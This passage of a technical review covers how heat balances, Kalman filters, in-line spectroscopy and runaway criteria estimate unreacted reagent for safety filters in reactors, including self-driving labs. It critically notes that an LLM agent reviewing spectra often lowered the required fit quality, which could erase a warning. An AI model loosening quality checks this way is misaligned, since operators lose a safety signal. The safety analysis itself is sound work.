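In the example with the deposit on the wall, suppose the reaction is releasing 50 W when the pump pauses. With 20 kJ accumulated, the time constant is 400 s, so the heat release falls to 61% after 200 s. The filter estimates 10 kJ and, because its UA is wrong, 62.5 W, so it predicts a time constant of 160 s and a fall to 29%. It still observes the fall to 61% correctly, because a wrong but constant UA changes every value of the heat release by the same factor. The mismatch between the two percentages therefore reveals the error. Multiplying 62.5 W by the observed 400 s gives an accumulation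 of 25 kJ, which is too high and therefore safe. The test does not work if the reaction has stalled, because there is no heat release to observe.

### Predicting and correcting with a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter is a standard algorithm for combining a model with noisy measurements. Despite its name, it blocks no commands. It repeats two steps. In the first, it predicts the next state from the model and calculates how uncertain the prediction is. In the second, it corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

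estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. For a quantity that a sensor measures directly,

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R the variance of the measurement's error. If the thermometer is much more precise than the prediction, K is close to 1 and the estimate nearly equals the reading.

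The filter also uses the same residual to correct its estimates of quantities that have no sensor. Suppose the contents are at exactly 60 °C and the estimated heat release is 50 W, with a standard deviation of 5 W. Over the next 10 seconds, an extra 5 W would warm the contents by 0.05 K, so the predicted temperature has a standard deviation of 0.05 K. The thermometer's noise has the same standard deviation, so K = 0.5. If the model predicts 60.0 °C and the thermometer reads 59.9 °C, the new temperature estimate is 59.95 °C.

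A lower temperature than predicted also suggests that the reaction is releasing less heat than estimated. The gain for the heat release is the covariance of the two errors divided by P + R:

(5 × 0.05) / (0.05² + 0.05²) = 50 W/K

The residual of −0.1 K therefore lowers the estimated heat release from 50 to 45 W. Further readings refine it.

The original Kalman filter requires linear equations. The heat balance is no longer linear once UA is also unknown, because it then multiplies two uncertain quantities, UA and a temperature difference. An extended Kalman filter replaces each curve with its tangent at the current estimate and recalculates the tangents at every step.

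Graichen, Hagenmeyer and Zeitz estimated the reaction heat and the heat-transfer coefficient U together in *Adaptive Feedforward Control with Parameter Estimation for the Chylla–Haase Polymerization Reactor*. The Chylla–Haase reactor is a standard control test problem based on an industrial reactor. The controller has to keep the temperature within 0.6 K of its target while U falls. U falls during each batch because the growing polymer thickens the mixture. It also falls from batch to batch because deposits build up on the wall, and operators clean the vessel only after the fifth batch.

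This Kalman filter updates seven quantities every 4 seconds, including the mass of unreacted monomer (the accumulation). It uses the temperature of the contents, the temperatures of the coolant entering and leaving the jacket, and the feed rate. The model assumes that the heat release is proportional to the unreacted monomer and that U changes in proportion to the polymer formed. To separate U from the heat release, the filter estimates the initial U while the vessel warms up, when there is no reaction heat. It then holds that value fixed and estimates only how fast U changes.

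In simulations, the estimates followed the true values well, and the estimated heat release fell without delay when the feed stopped. The controller using these estimates kept the temperature within 0.6 K even when the reaction ran 20% faster than the model assumed and the delays in the cooling circuit were 25% off. But the fast response at the end of the feed depends on the feed signal, so if a pump's log showed a stop while monomer kept flowing, the estimated accumulation would start to fall even though the true accumulation did not.

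de Sousa, de Almeida and Meleiro (2014), in *Controle de reatores de polimerização baseado na estimação de parâmetros*, estimated the reaction heat and UA for the same reactor from temperature measurements and simplified heat balances alone. This is easier to transfer between products because it needs less knowledge of each reaction. They also tested it in simulation.

All of these estimates depend on how the designer divides the uncertainty among the unmeasured quantities. If the settings allow the heat release to vary but treat UA as almost constant, an extended Kalman filter will attribute the effect of a fouled wall to a faster reaction, which is the unsafe error described above. The filter's reported uncertainty may also be small, because it is calculated from the same settings. Kozub and MacGregor (1992), in *State estimation for semi-batch polymerization reactors*, found that estimates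 became biased unless the model included extra states for disturbances and model errors. With enough well-chosen extra states, the extended Kalman filter handled a wide range of unknown disturbances.

Kozub and MacGregor also found that the filter could be slow to recover from a wrong starting state. This is a serious weakness when the feed lasts only 40 minutes and the starting amounts come from a record that may be false. They preferred to address it with a second extended Kalman filter that improves the estimate of the starting state as data arrive.

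### Unscented and moving-horizon estimators

A tangent can poorly approximate a reaction rate that grows exponentially with temperature. Suppose a reaction releases 50 W of heat at 60 °C, and this doubles with every 10 K rise. If the true temperature is equally likely to be 50 or 70 °C, the heat release is either 25 or 100 W, averaging 62.5 W. A tangent at 60 °C gives an average of 50 W. An unscented Kalman filter avoids this error by passing a small set of possible states through the full equations and calculating the average and spread of the results.

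Whether the estimate is usable can depend on the type of Kalman filter. Rincón, Esposito and colleagues (2013), in *Calorimetric Estimation Employing the Unscented Kalman Filter*, compared the unscented and extended types on batch polymerisations of vinyl acetate. The unscented filter gave good estimates of the conversion, the heat-transfer coefficient and the heat lost from the jacket, while the extended filter performed very poorly. Kozub and MacGregor had found the extended filter useful on a different polymerisation, so a good result for one reaction is weak evidence for another.

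At each step, a moving-horizon estimator searches for the sequence of states that best fits the model, the earlier estimate and a window of recent measurements, such as the last ten minutes. The search can exclude impossible answers, such as a negative amount of reagent or more heat released than the feed supplied. A basic extended Kalman filter has no such constraints and can estimate a negative concentration. However, the moving-horizon estimator has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and it may find a local optimum instead of the best overall solution.

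*Uncertainty-Informed Dynamic Risk Control of Safety-Critical Reaction Processes with Bayesian State Estimation* (Clevenger, Akundi and colleagues, 2024) proposes solving this problem in advance, so that the computer only has to look up the answer during the run. The estimator also calculates a set that bounds its errors, and the controller accounts for these bounds. For a safety filter, such a bound is more useful than a best estimate alone, because the limit on T_cf must hold for every accumulation the vessel might contain.

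### Experience on real reactors

The plain heat balance has the longest record. Schimetzek and Giesbrecht (1999), in *Absicherung von Zulaufreaktoren durch Überwachung der Reaktantenakkumulation mittels On‐line‐Energiebilanzierung*, applied it to numerous production cycles over two years at a chemical plant. The aim was to stop the feed before too much reactant accumulated for the reactor to remain safe if the cooling or stirrer failed. They found the results accurate and reproducible and judged the method reliable. Engineers have far more chances to correct UA and the baseline in a production plant that repeats the same process in the same vessel than in a laboratory that changes its reaction every day.

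A heat balance can be easier to transfer between vessels if it is adapted to each one. In *Monitoring System for Batch Reactors Using Adaptive Heat Balances*, Hessel, Kryk and colleagues ran an esterification in a laboratory reactor and a pilot plant, normally and with deliberate faults. Their system correctly recognised the faults in the pilot plant.

Hessel, Hilpert and colleagues combined a heat balance with a mass balance to estimate concentrations during a hydrogenation, a reaction that consumes hydrogen gas, and prepared the system for industrial testing (*Operational Experiences in Monitoring of Semi-Batch Hydrogenation*). Gas uptake can provide a second estimate of the reaction's progress. A deposit on the reactor wall distorts the heat balance but does not change how much hydrogen the reaction consumes, so a growing disagreement between the two estimates would point to an error in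 one of them.

Newer work has concentrated on control and has been done in simulation. *Real-Time Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Framework for Event-Triggered Switching* (Zhou, Ji and Matias, 2026) included an estimator in a controller that plans ahead with a detailed model of a polymerisation reactor. The controller completed batches faster than a conventional one and kept to the limits better. The comparison covers the whole controller, so it does not show how much the estimator contributed.

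Sophisticated estimation may not always be worthwhile. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (Zhou and Matias, 2026) compares a similar planning controller, in which an extended Kalman filter updates the heat of reaction and UA every second, with a much simpler design that adjusts the feed according to how much cooling the temperature controller requests. Batch times were comparable, even though the simulated reactor differed from the model.

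Cooling demand is a good guide to reaction speed, but it reflects only the heat that the reaction is releasing now. If the reaction stalls, cooling demand drops, and a controller that relied on this signal alone would increase the feed. A safety filter therefore still needs an estimate of how much unreacted reagent has accumulated, even if the simple controller performs well in normal operation.

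### What a heat balance averages away

Every estimator described so far treats the contents as one evenly mixed liquid. Suppose the stirrer slows down and half of the reaction's 50 W comes from the 5% of the liquid nearest the feed tube. If that liquid did not mix with the rest, it would warm at 0.5 K per second. The total heat release would still be 50 W, so the heat balance would look normal while a hot spot formed.

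T_cf has the same limitation because it assumes that the heat of the accumulated reagent spreads over the whole vessel. In the running example, 20 kJ warms all the contents by 20 K. If the reagent has formed a second liquid layer with a quarter of the total heat capacity and reacts there, it can warm that layer by 80 K, to 140 °C. Even when the balance correctly shows 20 kJ of accumulation, it cannot show where the reagent is or how fast it would react if someone restarted the stirrer and mixed the layers.

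If a slow side reaction releases 5 W during the 20 minutes of feed, the heat balance counts an extra 6 kJ as progress in the main reaction, and T_cf comes out at 74 °C when it should be 80 °C. The side reaction may also have a large amount of heat still to release, which T_cf does not include.

An even slower reaction can disappear in the measurement error. If the heat balance is accurate to 5 W, it can't reveal a decomposition that releases 2 W at 60 °C. If the decomposition's rate doubles or triples with every 10 K, it will release between 32 and 160 W at 100 °C, the highest temperature that the limit on T_cf allows after a cooling failure. Even 32 W would warm the uncooled contents by about 2 K per minute, and the rate would keep rising. To distinguish such a reaction from the main one while it is still slow, the filter needs either a measurement that responds to particular substances,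 such as a spectrum, or results from laboratory tests of the mixture before the run.

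## What does in-line spectroscopy add, and how can it mislead?

An in-line spectrometer, which measures through a probe in the vessel or in an attached loop of tubing, can detect reagent before it reacts, whereas a heat balance detects it only afterward. Each spectrum also reflects the current contents of the mixture, including any reagent left over from an earlier run, which the heat balance misses.

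To use a spectrum for safety, the filter has to convert a concentration c into heat:

Q_acc = c × V × |ΔH|

where V is the volume and ΔH the heat of reaction per mole. In the running example, the contents fill about 0.6 litres and the reagent releases about 130 kJ per mole, so each 0.1 mol/L of unreacted reagent can release 7.8 kJ. The 40 kJ limit corresponds to 0.51 mol/L.

Using a spectrum also makes the estimate less sensitive to an error in the heat of reaction. With 20 kJ accumulated halfway through the feed, a heat of reaction 16% too low reduced the heat-balance estimate of T_cf from 80 to 70 °C, because the error applied to all the reagent fed. With a spectrum, the error applies only to the reagent still present, and the estimate is 77 °C.

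### From a signal to a concentration

Molecules absorb infrared light at frequencies that depend on their chemical bonds. Absorbance is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the light sent in to the light that gets through, so an absorbance of 1 means a tenth gets through and 2 means a hundredth. Beer's law states that absorbance is proportional to concentration and to the length of the light's path through the sample. In a mixture, the absorbances of the substances add up.

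A Raman spectrometer measures scattered light, which gets stronger with concentration but also with the laser's power. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures radio signals from atomic nuclei, usually hydrogen, in a magnetic field. The area of a peak is proportional to the number of nuclei that produce it, so one reference substance can calibrate the peaks of all other substances.

Bands from different substances often overlap. Suppose the reagent and the product in the running example absorb like this in three infrared bands:

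| Substance at 1 mol/L | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagent | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A mixture with 0.2 mol/L of reagent and 0.6 mol/L of product has absorbances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The best fit to all three bands gives

reagent = (5A₁ + 2A₂ − A₃) / 6

which is (1.0 + 0.8 − 0.6) / 6 = 0.2 mol/L, or 15.6 kJ. Band 3 has a negative weight because it corrects for the product's share of band 2.

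Chemists often lack the spectrum of every pure substance, so they calibrate with mixtures of known composition. Partial least squares, a common calibration method, finds a few patterns in the mixtures' spectra that vary with the concentration. It produces a formula like the one above, with a weight for each of perhaps several hundred wavelengths.

### Speed, sensitivity and samples

In a clean solution, infrared, Raman and benchtop NMR instruments can usually detect about 0.01 mol/L if they measure for long enough, although a substance with a weak signal may need ten times that. In the running example, 0.01 mol/L corresponds to less than 1 kJ, so sensitivity is rarely what limits an estimate of the accumulation. The methods differ more in speed and in how they fail:

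| Method | Usual time per result | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared probe | Seconds to a minute | A film or bubble covers the probe; solvent bands hide weak ones |
| Raman probe | Seconds to minutes | Fluorescence swamps the signal; solids scatter the laser |
| Benchtop NMR | Seconds for one scan, minutes for many | Peaks overlap; solids are missing from the spectrum; bubbles blur the peaks |
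| Liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry | Minutes | The sample changes before the analysis; different substances have the same mass |

Averaging more scans makes an NMR spectrum clearer but takes longer, and the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of the number of scans. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) used 64 scans per sample, which gives eight times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single scan. If each scan takes five seconds, the spectrum takes over five minutes, and in that time the pump in the running example adds enough reagent to release 16 kJ. The paper's chromatography method took three and a half minutes per sample. Robots also had to carry the samples to both instruments.

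A probe in the vessel avoids the errors that arise when a sample changes before it is analysed. *Automation isn't automatic* (Christensen, Yunker and colleagues, 2021) describes a palladium-catalysed coupling followed with two forms of liquid chromatography, one that analysed samples immediately and one that analysed them after they had stood for a while. Nobody had found an effective way to stop the chemistry in the waiting samples, so palladium and oxygen went on decomposing the reactants. A filter that relied on such an old sample would underestimate how much reactant had accumulated in the vessel.

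### A confident number for an unfamiliar mixture

The formula for the reagent concentration returns a number for any three absorbances, even if the mixture contains something else entirely. Billeter, Neuhold and colleagues (2008), in *Uncertainties and error propagation in kinetic hard-modelling of spectroscopic data*, write that partial least squares, neural networks and similar calibrations can only interpolate between the mixtures used to build them. An AI agent that explores new solvents, temperatures or reagents will repeatedly leave that range, but the software will still report concentrations to three decimal places.

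Two standard tests can warn of this. Hotelling's T² measures how far a mixture lies from the centre of the calibration set. For patterns that vary independently, it is

T² = sum of ((value − mean) / standard deviation)²

The spectral residual, usually called Q, measures how much of the spectrum the model cannot reproduce. The software rebuilds the spectrum from the calculated concentrations, subtracts it from the measured one, and adds up the squares of the differences.

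In the example, the patterns are simply the two concentrations. Suppose the calibration used 30 mixtures from normal runs, with a mean of 0.15 mol/L and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the reagent, and a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for the product. A reasonable alarm limit for T² is then about 12, which 1% of normal mixtures would exceed. If the noise in each band is 0.005, the corresponding limit for Q is about 0.0002. Here are four mixtures that the filter might encounter:

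| Mixture | Absorbances | True reagent (mol/L) | Calculated reagent (mol/L) | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Reaction has stalled | 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49 | 0 |
| Unknown by-product absorbs in band 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate absorbs exactly like the product | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0 |

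The by-product halves the calculated accumulation, from 15.6 to 7.8 kJ. T² does not detect the error, because the calculated concentrations are within their usual range. Q does detect it, because band 2 is the average of bands 1 and 3 in any mixture of reagent and product. Here that average is 0.7, but the instrument measured 0.4 in band 2.

When the reaction stalls, only T² gives a warning. The calculated value is correct because the example follows Beer's law exactly, but a real calibration might be wrong this far outside its range. Normal runs never contain 0.5 mol/L of reagent, so a calibration built from them does not cover the dangerous case. A filter should treat a high T² as a reason to stop the feed. If it discarded the reading and kept using the previous one, it would lose the evidence that 39 kJ has accumulated.

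Neither test detects the intermediate. If 0.1 mol/L of it is present and can still release 100 kJ per mole, the vessel holds 6 kJ more than the filter calculates. Only a measurement that distinguishes the intermediate from the product could reveal this.

### Temperature, strong absorption, bubbles and deposits

Warming shifts and broadens absorption bands. If the mixture from the stalled reaction warms and the reagent's absorbance in band 1 drops by 10%, the calculated accumulation falls from 39 to about 36 kJ, and Q rises to 0.0004, only twice its limit. A reactor's calibration therefore needs mixtures at several temperatures, including some above normal.

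At high concentrations, measured absorbance stops rising in proportion to concentration, partly because stray light reaches the detector without passing through the sample. With 1% stray light, a true absorbance of 2 reads as 1.70 and a true absorbance of 3 as 1.96. If a single band with a true absorbance of 3 represented 40 kJ of reagent, the filter would calculate only 26 kJ.

Many infrared probes avoid such strong absorption by reflecting the light inside a crystal that touches the liquid. The light reaches only about a micrometre beyond the crystal's surface, which keeps the absorbance low but means the probe measures only a very thin layer. If 86% of the signal comes from the first micrometre, a deposit of that thickness leaves only 14% of the signal to come from the liquid. A deposit containing no reagent would then reduce a true accumulation of 20 kJ to a reading of less than 3 kJ.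 If the deposit were crystallised product, the spectrum would look like that of a nearly complete reaction.

A bubble that covers half the crystal halves every band. The normal mixture then gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which passes both tests, and the filter calculates half the true accumulation. The filter can detect this by checking a solvent band, because the solvent's concentration changes little. If that band has also halved, half of the crystal has probably lost contact with the liquid.

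Undissolved reagent causes a different error. Suppose the reagent dissolves only up to 0.2 mol/L and the rest crystallises or forms a second layer. The infrared reading then levels off at 15.6 kJ no matter how much the pump adds, almost exactly as it would in a normal run. NMR also misses most solids. Raman can detect them, but the particles change how much laser light reaches the detector. The pump's log and the heat balance would show that much more reagent had gone in than had reacted or remained in solution.

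### Fitting a known reaction

Kinetic hard-modelling replaces the calibration mixtures with a model of the reaction. The software starts from a rate law, a formula that gives the speed of each reaction at given concentrations, and calculates how the concentrations should change over time. Beer's law for all times and wavelengths together is

Y = CA + R

Y contains the measured absorbances, C the calculated concentrations, A the spectra of the pure substances and R the remaining differences. For any trial set of rate constants, the software can calculate the best-fitting spectra A, so nobody has to measure them beforehand. It then adjusts the rate constants until R is as small as possible. A correct rate law also holds at untested concentrations, so this method can extrapolate where a calibration cannot.

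During later runs, the software keeps the rate constants fixed and looks for errors in the starting amounts. *Online optimisation and detection of process upset in semi-batch reactors* outlines the procedure. The pump first adds a small test dose, and the software fits the model to the infrared, ultraviolet or heat signal to correct the initial concentrations. It then uses the corrected values to choose the best feed rate or temperature, and keeps testing for upsets. If it finds one, it prompts the operator to act, for instance by shutting down the reactor.

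In the running example, a one-minute test dose adds 3 kJ, so it can raise T_cf by at most 3 K. If the reagent lasts five minutes on average before reacting, about 63% of the dose should be gone after a five-minute pause. An unchanged reagent band would show that the reaction has not started, while the vessel holds only 3 kJ of unreleased heat instead of 40. But the dose amounts to only 0.04 mol/L, which is close to the detection limit, so noise could obscure the result. Under the procedure, the operator can add more reagent if the fit fails, which may happen because of an early upset or because the dose was too small. Adding more is risky until someone has ruled out an upset, because the second dose adds to whatever has accumulated.

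Billeter, Neuhold and colleagues tested the method in simulation in *Real-Time Kinetic Hard-Modelling for the Optimisation of Reaction Conditions*. In one test, the vessel contained 15% less reactant than the recipe specified and the feed was 15% too concentrated. The fit to ultraviolet spectra determined the corrected values to within 0.2%, and the fit to the heat signal to within 1.7%. The heat signal carries less information about which substances are present because it is a single number at each moment, while a spectrum contains many.

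They then added a contaminant to the feed that reacted with the material in the vessel but was not in the model. The unexplained part of the signal grew in both the spectra and the heat data. Comparing the results with known spectra and known heats of reaction generally gave a clearer warning than this growth did. With one part of contaminant to 20 parts of reagent, a score for how well the product's known spectrum matched the data fell from 97.6% to 78.3%. The same score for the reactant already in the vessel fell only from 99.5% to 98.5%, so the clarity of the warning depends on the choice of reference spectrum. According to the presentation, the next step is a test on a real, simple reaction. Earlier, *On-Line Optimization of a Batch Reaction*, by Alam, Rhinehart and colleagues, used spectra to update a reaction model during a batch, with both experimental and simulated examples, but its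 aim was to improve the recipe.

The method assumes that someone has already identified the reactions and measured their rate constants. A self-driving laboratory that tries a new reaction has neither piece of information. The basic equation also assumes that the baseline stays constant over time, but a growing deposit or a passing bubble changes it.

A less obvious limitation arises when one reactant is in large excess, as in the running example. The reaction is then nearly first-order, so the same fraction of the remaining reagent reacts each minute however much is present. Its decay curve has the same shape for 20 kJ of reagent as for 40 kJ. If the software also has to estimate the reagent's spectrum, it can fit the same data with twice the concentration and half the absorbance per mole. The filter needs either the reagent's known spectrum or the heat signal and a known heat of reaction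 to distinguish the two amounts.

The uncertainty that such a fit reports is usually too small. Billeter and colleagues (2008) ran the reaction of benzophenone with phenylhydrazine 17 times, following it with infrared and ultraviolet probes. They calculated how errors in the starting concentrations and the dosing rate would affect the rate constant. With these errors included, the uncertainty predicted from a single run was 80% of the actual spread between runs for ultraviolet and 40% for infrared. The dosing pump contributed most of the predicted error. The conditions were favourable. A calorimeter kept about 35 mL of liquid within 0.04 °C of its target temperature, except during dosing, when the temperature changed by up to 0.5 °C.

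### An isomer with the same mass

*Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced an unexpected ring-shaped by-product along with the intended substance. The two were isomers, which have the same atoms in different arrangements and therefore the same mass, so mass spectrometry could not distinguish them. The laboratory continued with later steps and ended up with a complex mixture. *Safe-SDL* classes this as mainly a scientific failure, but warns that the same kind of error in the state estimate could lead to unsafe operations.

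*Safe-SDL* cites two articles for the incident, but one of them, by Christensen and colleagues, does not describe it. Dai and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported a similar case that is much better documented. Their software chose which reactions to continue after comparing NMR spectra with results from liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry. In one of the last reactions, the product formed an extra ring, and neither chromatography nor mass spectrometry could distinguish it from the intended substance. A person noticed the difference in the NMR data, and X-ray crystallography confirmed it. Because this was the final synthetic stage, the case does not support the part of the *Safe-SDL* story about later steps.

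The laboratory had recorded the NMR spectrum that revealed the mistake, but the team had programmed the software to judge the final products by chromatography and mass spectrometry alone, because NMR peaks overlapped too much on the small 80 MHz instrument. NMR could reveal the ring because it responds to the surroundings of each hydrogen atom, while a mass spectrometer measures the mass of the whole molecule.

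In another experiment, the same laboratory searched for metal-containing cage molecules and required every candidate to pass both NMR and mass spectrometry. Each test on its own let through false positives, and only 2 of 18 combinations passed both. However, both tests used material from the same sample, so if that sample had not represented the vessel's contents, both results would have been misleading.

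A spectrometer and a heat balance can share a cause of error too. In the running example, a deposit on the vessel wall made the heat balance give 10 kJ of accumulation instead of 20 kJ. If the same material coats the infrared probe, the spectrum also gives too low a value, so the two estimates may agree fairly well while both are wrong in the dangerous direction. Checking the solvent band or measuring UA separately would reveal the error.

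### A language model that reviews failed analyses

Software that turns spectra into numbers sometimes fails outright, and a person must then decide whether the data are usable. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026) gave this job to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested it on 203 archived spectra of thin gallium oxide films. A fixed program calculated a measure of optical quality from each spectrum, and the agent could accept the result, adjust a few of the program's settings or decline to give a value. The agent had at most three attempts per spectrum and could not alter the data.

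The program succeeded on 183 spectra and failed on 20. The agent recovered a value for 16 of the failures and declined to give one for the other 4. One of those four spectra had several broad shoulders where the analysis required a single clear edge. When the agent explicitly refuses, a safety filter can treat the measurement as missing instead of acting on a value forced from an unsuitable spectrum.

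This was materials data, and no reaction or safety decision depended on it. The agent also left all 183 completed results unchanged, so the study does not show whether it can recognise an analysis that finishes normally but gives a wrong value, as a calibration does when the mixture contains an unknown by-product. In nine of the 16 recoveries, the agent only lowered the required quality of fit, from 0.995 to between 0.989 and 0.994 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That may be reasonable for ranking films, but in a reactor a poorer fit can be the first sign of an unexpected substance, and an agent allowed to lower the threshold could remove that warning.

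## Can a runaway be recognised from temperature readings alone?

A heat balance requires a heat of reaction and a value for UA, and a spectrometer requires a calibration or a rate law. A laboratory trying a new reaction may have none of these, but its vessel almost certainly has a thermometer. In their patent *On-line early warning detection system of runaway initiation using chaos theory techniques*, Zaldivar and Strozzi describe the same problem in factories that make many products in small amounts, where modelling every reaction can cost more than it is worth. They wanted an alarm that works for any reaction and needs only temperature readings.

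### Alarms on temperature, slope and acceleration

The simplest alarm sounds when the temperature exceeds a limit. The right limit is difficult to know beforehand for an unfamiliar mixture. The alarm also stays silent while unreacted reagent builds up at a normal temperature.

A second type of alarm responds to the slope of the temperature, dT/dt. Suppose its limit is 0.01 K/s. If an operator warms the vessel in the running example at 1 K per minute before the feed, the slope is 0.017 K/s and triggers a false alarm. A decomposition that releases 5 W in the uncooled vessel produces a slope of only 0.005 K/s at first. If its rate doubles with every 10 K rise, the slope takes 24 minutes to reach the limit, which is half the time to the runaway.

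The third type responds to acceleration, because the temperature rises more and more slowly in an ordinary warm-up but faster and faster in a runaway. Under the Thomas and Bowes criterion, the alarm sounds when the temperature is rising and its second derivative is positive. This criterion can also miss a dangerous rise. Suppose the contents are at 90 °C with 14 kJ accumulated when the cooling and feed stop, and the reaction rate doubles with every 10 K. The loss of reagent then slows the reaction slightly more than the warming speeds it up, so the temperature climbs to 104 °C, past the limit of 100 °C, without accelerating.

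The criterion can also raise a false alarm in a normal run. Kouhili, Vernières-Hassimi and Estel (2022), in *Performance of Runaway Detection in a Batch Reactor using Thermal Runaway Criteria*, simulated a batch reaction between formic acid and hydrogen peroxide. The reaction started slowly and then sped up, as it normally does, and the alarm sounded before anything had gone wrong.

Noise is a bigger problem. If the cooling fails in the running example with 40 kJ accumulated at 60 °C, the contents warm at 0.13 K/s, and this rate initially grows by 0.0008 to 0.0015 K/s every second. With one reading per second and random errors of 0.05 K, the calculated acceleration has an error of about 0.12 K/s², roughly 100 times the true value. Taking readings 30 seconds apart reduces the error to 0.00014 K/s², which is small enough to detect the acceleration. But the calculation needs three readings,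 which take a minute, and the contents warm by about 10 K in that time.

The Hub and Jones criterion adds the jacket temperature. The alarm sounds only if the second derivative is positive and the temperature difference between contents and jacket is also growing. This rules out many cases in which the jacket is heating the contents. Zaldivar and Strozzi point out that an autocatalytic reaction, which speeds up as its product accumulates, always sets off the alarm unless someone raises the limits above zero, even when the effect is harmless.

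### Deriving the divergence criterion

Strozzi, Zaldívar and colleagues (1999), in *On-Line runaway detection in batch reactors using chaos theory techniques*, proposed a criterion based on how small differences between runs develop. Many copies of a vessel with slightly different temperatures and accumulations would form a small patch on a graph of accumulation against temperature. In a stable reaction the patch shrinks as the copies become more alike, but in a runaway it can expand because the temperature gap between a slightly warmer copy and the others keeps growing.

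For a batch reaction with a jacket at constant temperature, two equations describe the movement of each copy:

dT/dt = (k Q_acc − UA(T − T_j)) / C

dQ_acc/dt = −k Q_acc

Here k is the fraction of the remaining reagent that reacts per second. A temperature rise of one kelvin increases k by a × k, where a is 0.07 if k doubles with every 10 K and 0.11 if it triples.

The divergence is the sum of two partial derivatives. The first is the effect of a small change in T on dT/dt, which is a k Q_acc/C − UA/C. The second is the effect of a small change in Q_acc on dQ_acc/dt, which is −k. Together they give

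div = a k Q_acc/C − UA/C − k

The divergence is the relative rate at which the patch's area grows. Its first term represents the feedback between temperature and reaction rate, which cooling and reagent consumption counteract. A constant feed adds a fixed amount to dQ_acc/dt but does not change the divergence.

In the running example, k is 1/300 per second at 60 °C and UA/C is 0.005 per second. A normal run with 15 kJ accumulated has a divergence between −0.005 and −0.003 per second, so the patch shrinks. With 40 kJ accumulated, the divergence is between +0.001 and +0.006 per second, so the patch grows, and at the upper value it doubles in area in less than two minutes.

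The criterion is closely related to the acceleration alarm. Without cooling or feed, the second derivative of the temperature equals the heating rate times the divergence, so both turn positive at the same moment. If a jacket at constant temperature cools the contents, the divergence turns positive first. This agrees with a simulation in the patent, where the new criterion gave the same boundary as Hub and Jones for mildly exothermic reactions and a slightly more conservative one for strongly exothermic reactions.

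Because the divergence is a sum, a stable term can hide an unstable one. If the jacket temperature is a third variable and the jacket liquid takes 100 seconds to follow its supply, its equation contributes −0.01 per second or lower. This outweighs the +0.006 from the reaction, even though the contents are as unstable as before. Copelli, Torretta and colleagues (2013), in *On the divergence criterion for runaway detection*, found that such terms made the original criterion miss runaways in semi-batch reactors with temperature control. Their version keeps only the terms for variables that affect heat production, and they checked it against published experiments on two reactions. However, it requires the reaction's equations, so it does not directly fix an alarm that has only temperature readings.

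### Replacing the unknown accumulation with past temperatures

The formula for the divergence contains k and Q_acc, which the thermometer does not measure. Delay-coordinate reconstruction replaces the missing variable with an earlier temperature. Suppose the contents are at 60 °C and the jacket is at 50 °C. If the contents were also at 60 °C twenty seconds ago, the reaction is releasing 50 W. If they were at 59 °C, it is releasing about 100 W, so twice as much reagent must be present. The earlier temperature therefore distinguishes states that have the same present temperature, and the software can follow a patch on a graph of present against past temperature without knowing k.

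A theorem guarantees that enough delayed readings can represent the state unambiguously. For a system of two variables, the version quoted in the patent requires five readings. Zaldivar and Strozzi use two, which may still be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Their design has three thermometers at different places in the vessel. Each supplies one point, made up of its current reading and its reading one delay earlier. The software chooses the delay from how quickly the readings stop resembling earlier ones. It then calculates the area of the parallelogram that the three points define:

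div = ln(area now / area earlier) / time between them

An alarm sounds if the calculated divergence is positive. Suppose the points are (60.0, 59.0), (60.2, 59.1) and (60.1, 59.3), which give an area of 0.05. Ten seconds later the pattern is the same, except that noise has raised one reading by 0.05 K. The area becomes 0.065 and the calculated divergence is +0.026 per second, several times larger than any true value in the running example. In a well-stirred vessel the three temperatures hardly differ, so noise makes up much of the area.

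Strozzi and colleagues write that reconstruction preserves the divergence, and in simulated batches they found that the reconstructed value compared well with the theoretical one. Strictly, a change of coordinates preserves the growth rate only if it stretches the graph equally along the whole path, and a runaway is too short for differences in stretching to average out. With a short delay in the running example, the reconstructed value is too high by *a* times the heating rate. At 0.05 K/s this adds 0.004 to 0.005 per second, which can make a normal run's negative value positive.

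Later versions multiply the changes in several coordinates between two moments to get a "phase-space volume", and sound the alarm when this volume grows by more than a threshold. They can work with one thermometer in the contents. If the coordinates are the current temperature and an earlier one, the volume is in effect a product of two heating rates, so it grows when the heating accelerates.

### The AWARD trials

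In *A general criterion to define runaway limits in chemical reactors* (2003), Zaldívar, Cano and colleagues extended the criterion to several types of reaction and to batch, semi-batch and continuous reactors. In *On-line runaway detection in isoperibolic batch and semibatch reactors* (2004), Bosch, Strozzi and colleagues calculated it from temperature measurements alone for vessels with a constant jacket temperature. Both papers appeared during AWARD, a European project that ran from 2001 to 2005 with a budget of €3.7 million. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one of the project's aims was to reduce the number of thermometers inside the reactor.

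Cusco, Zaldívar Comenges and colleagues summarise the tests in *Prevention, Detection and Mitigation of Runaway Reactions*. In a 2-litre calorimeter, the device detected runaways about 60 seconds before a slope alarm set at 0.01 K/s. In a pilot plant, it distinguished two runaways from a slow reaction that came close to running away. In a 2,500-litre reactor, it detected the runaways without false alarms during heating, addition or cooling. It did so up to about 10 minutes before a slope alarm would have, even assuming that smoothing had removed the noise from the slope. The device ran in real time only in the last of these large experiments, and the team analysed the others afterwards.

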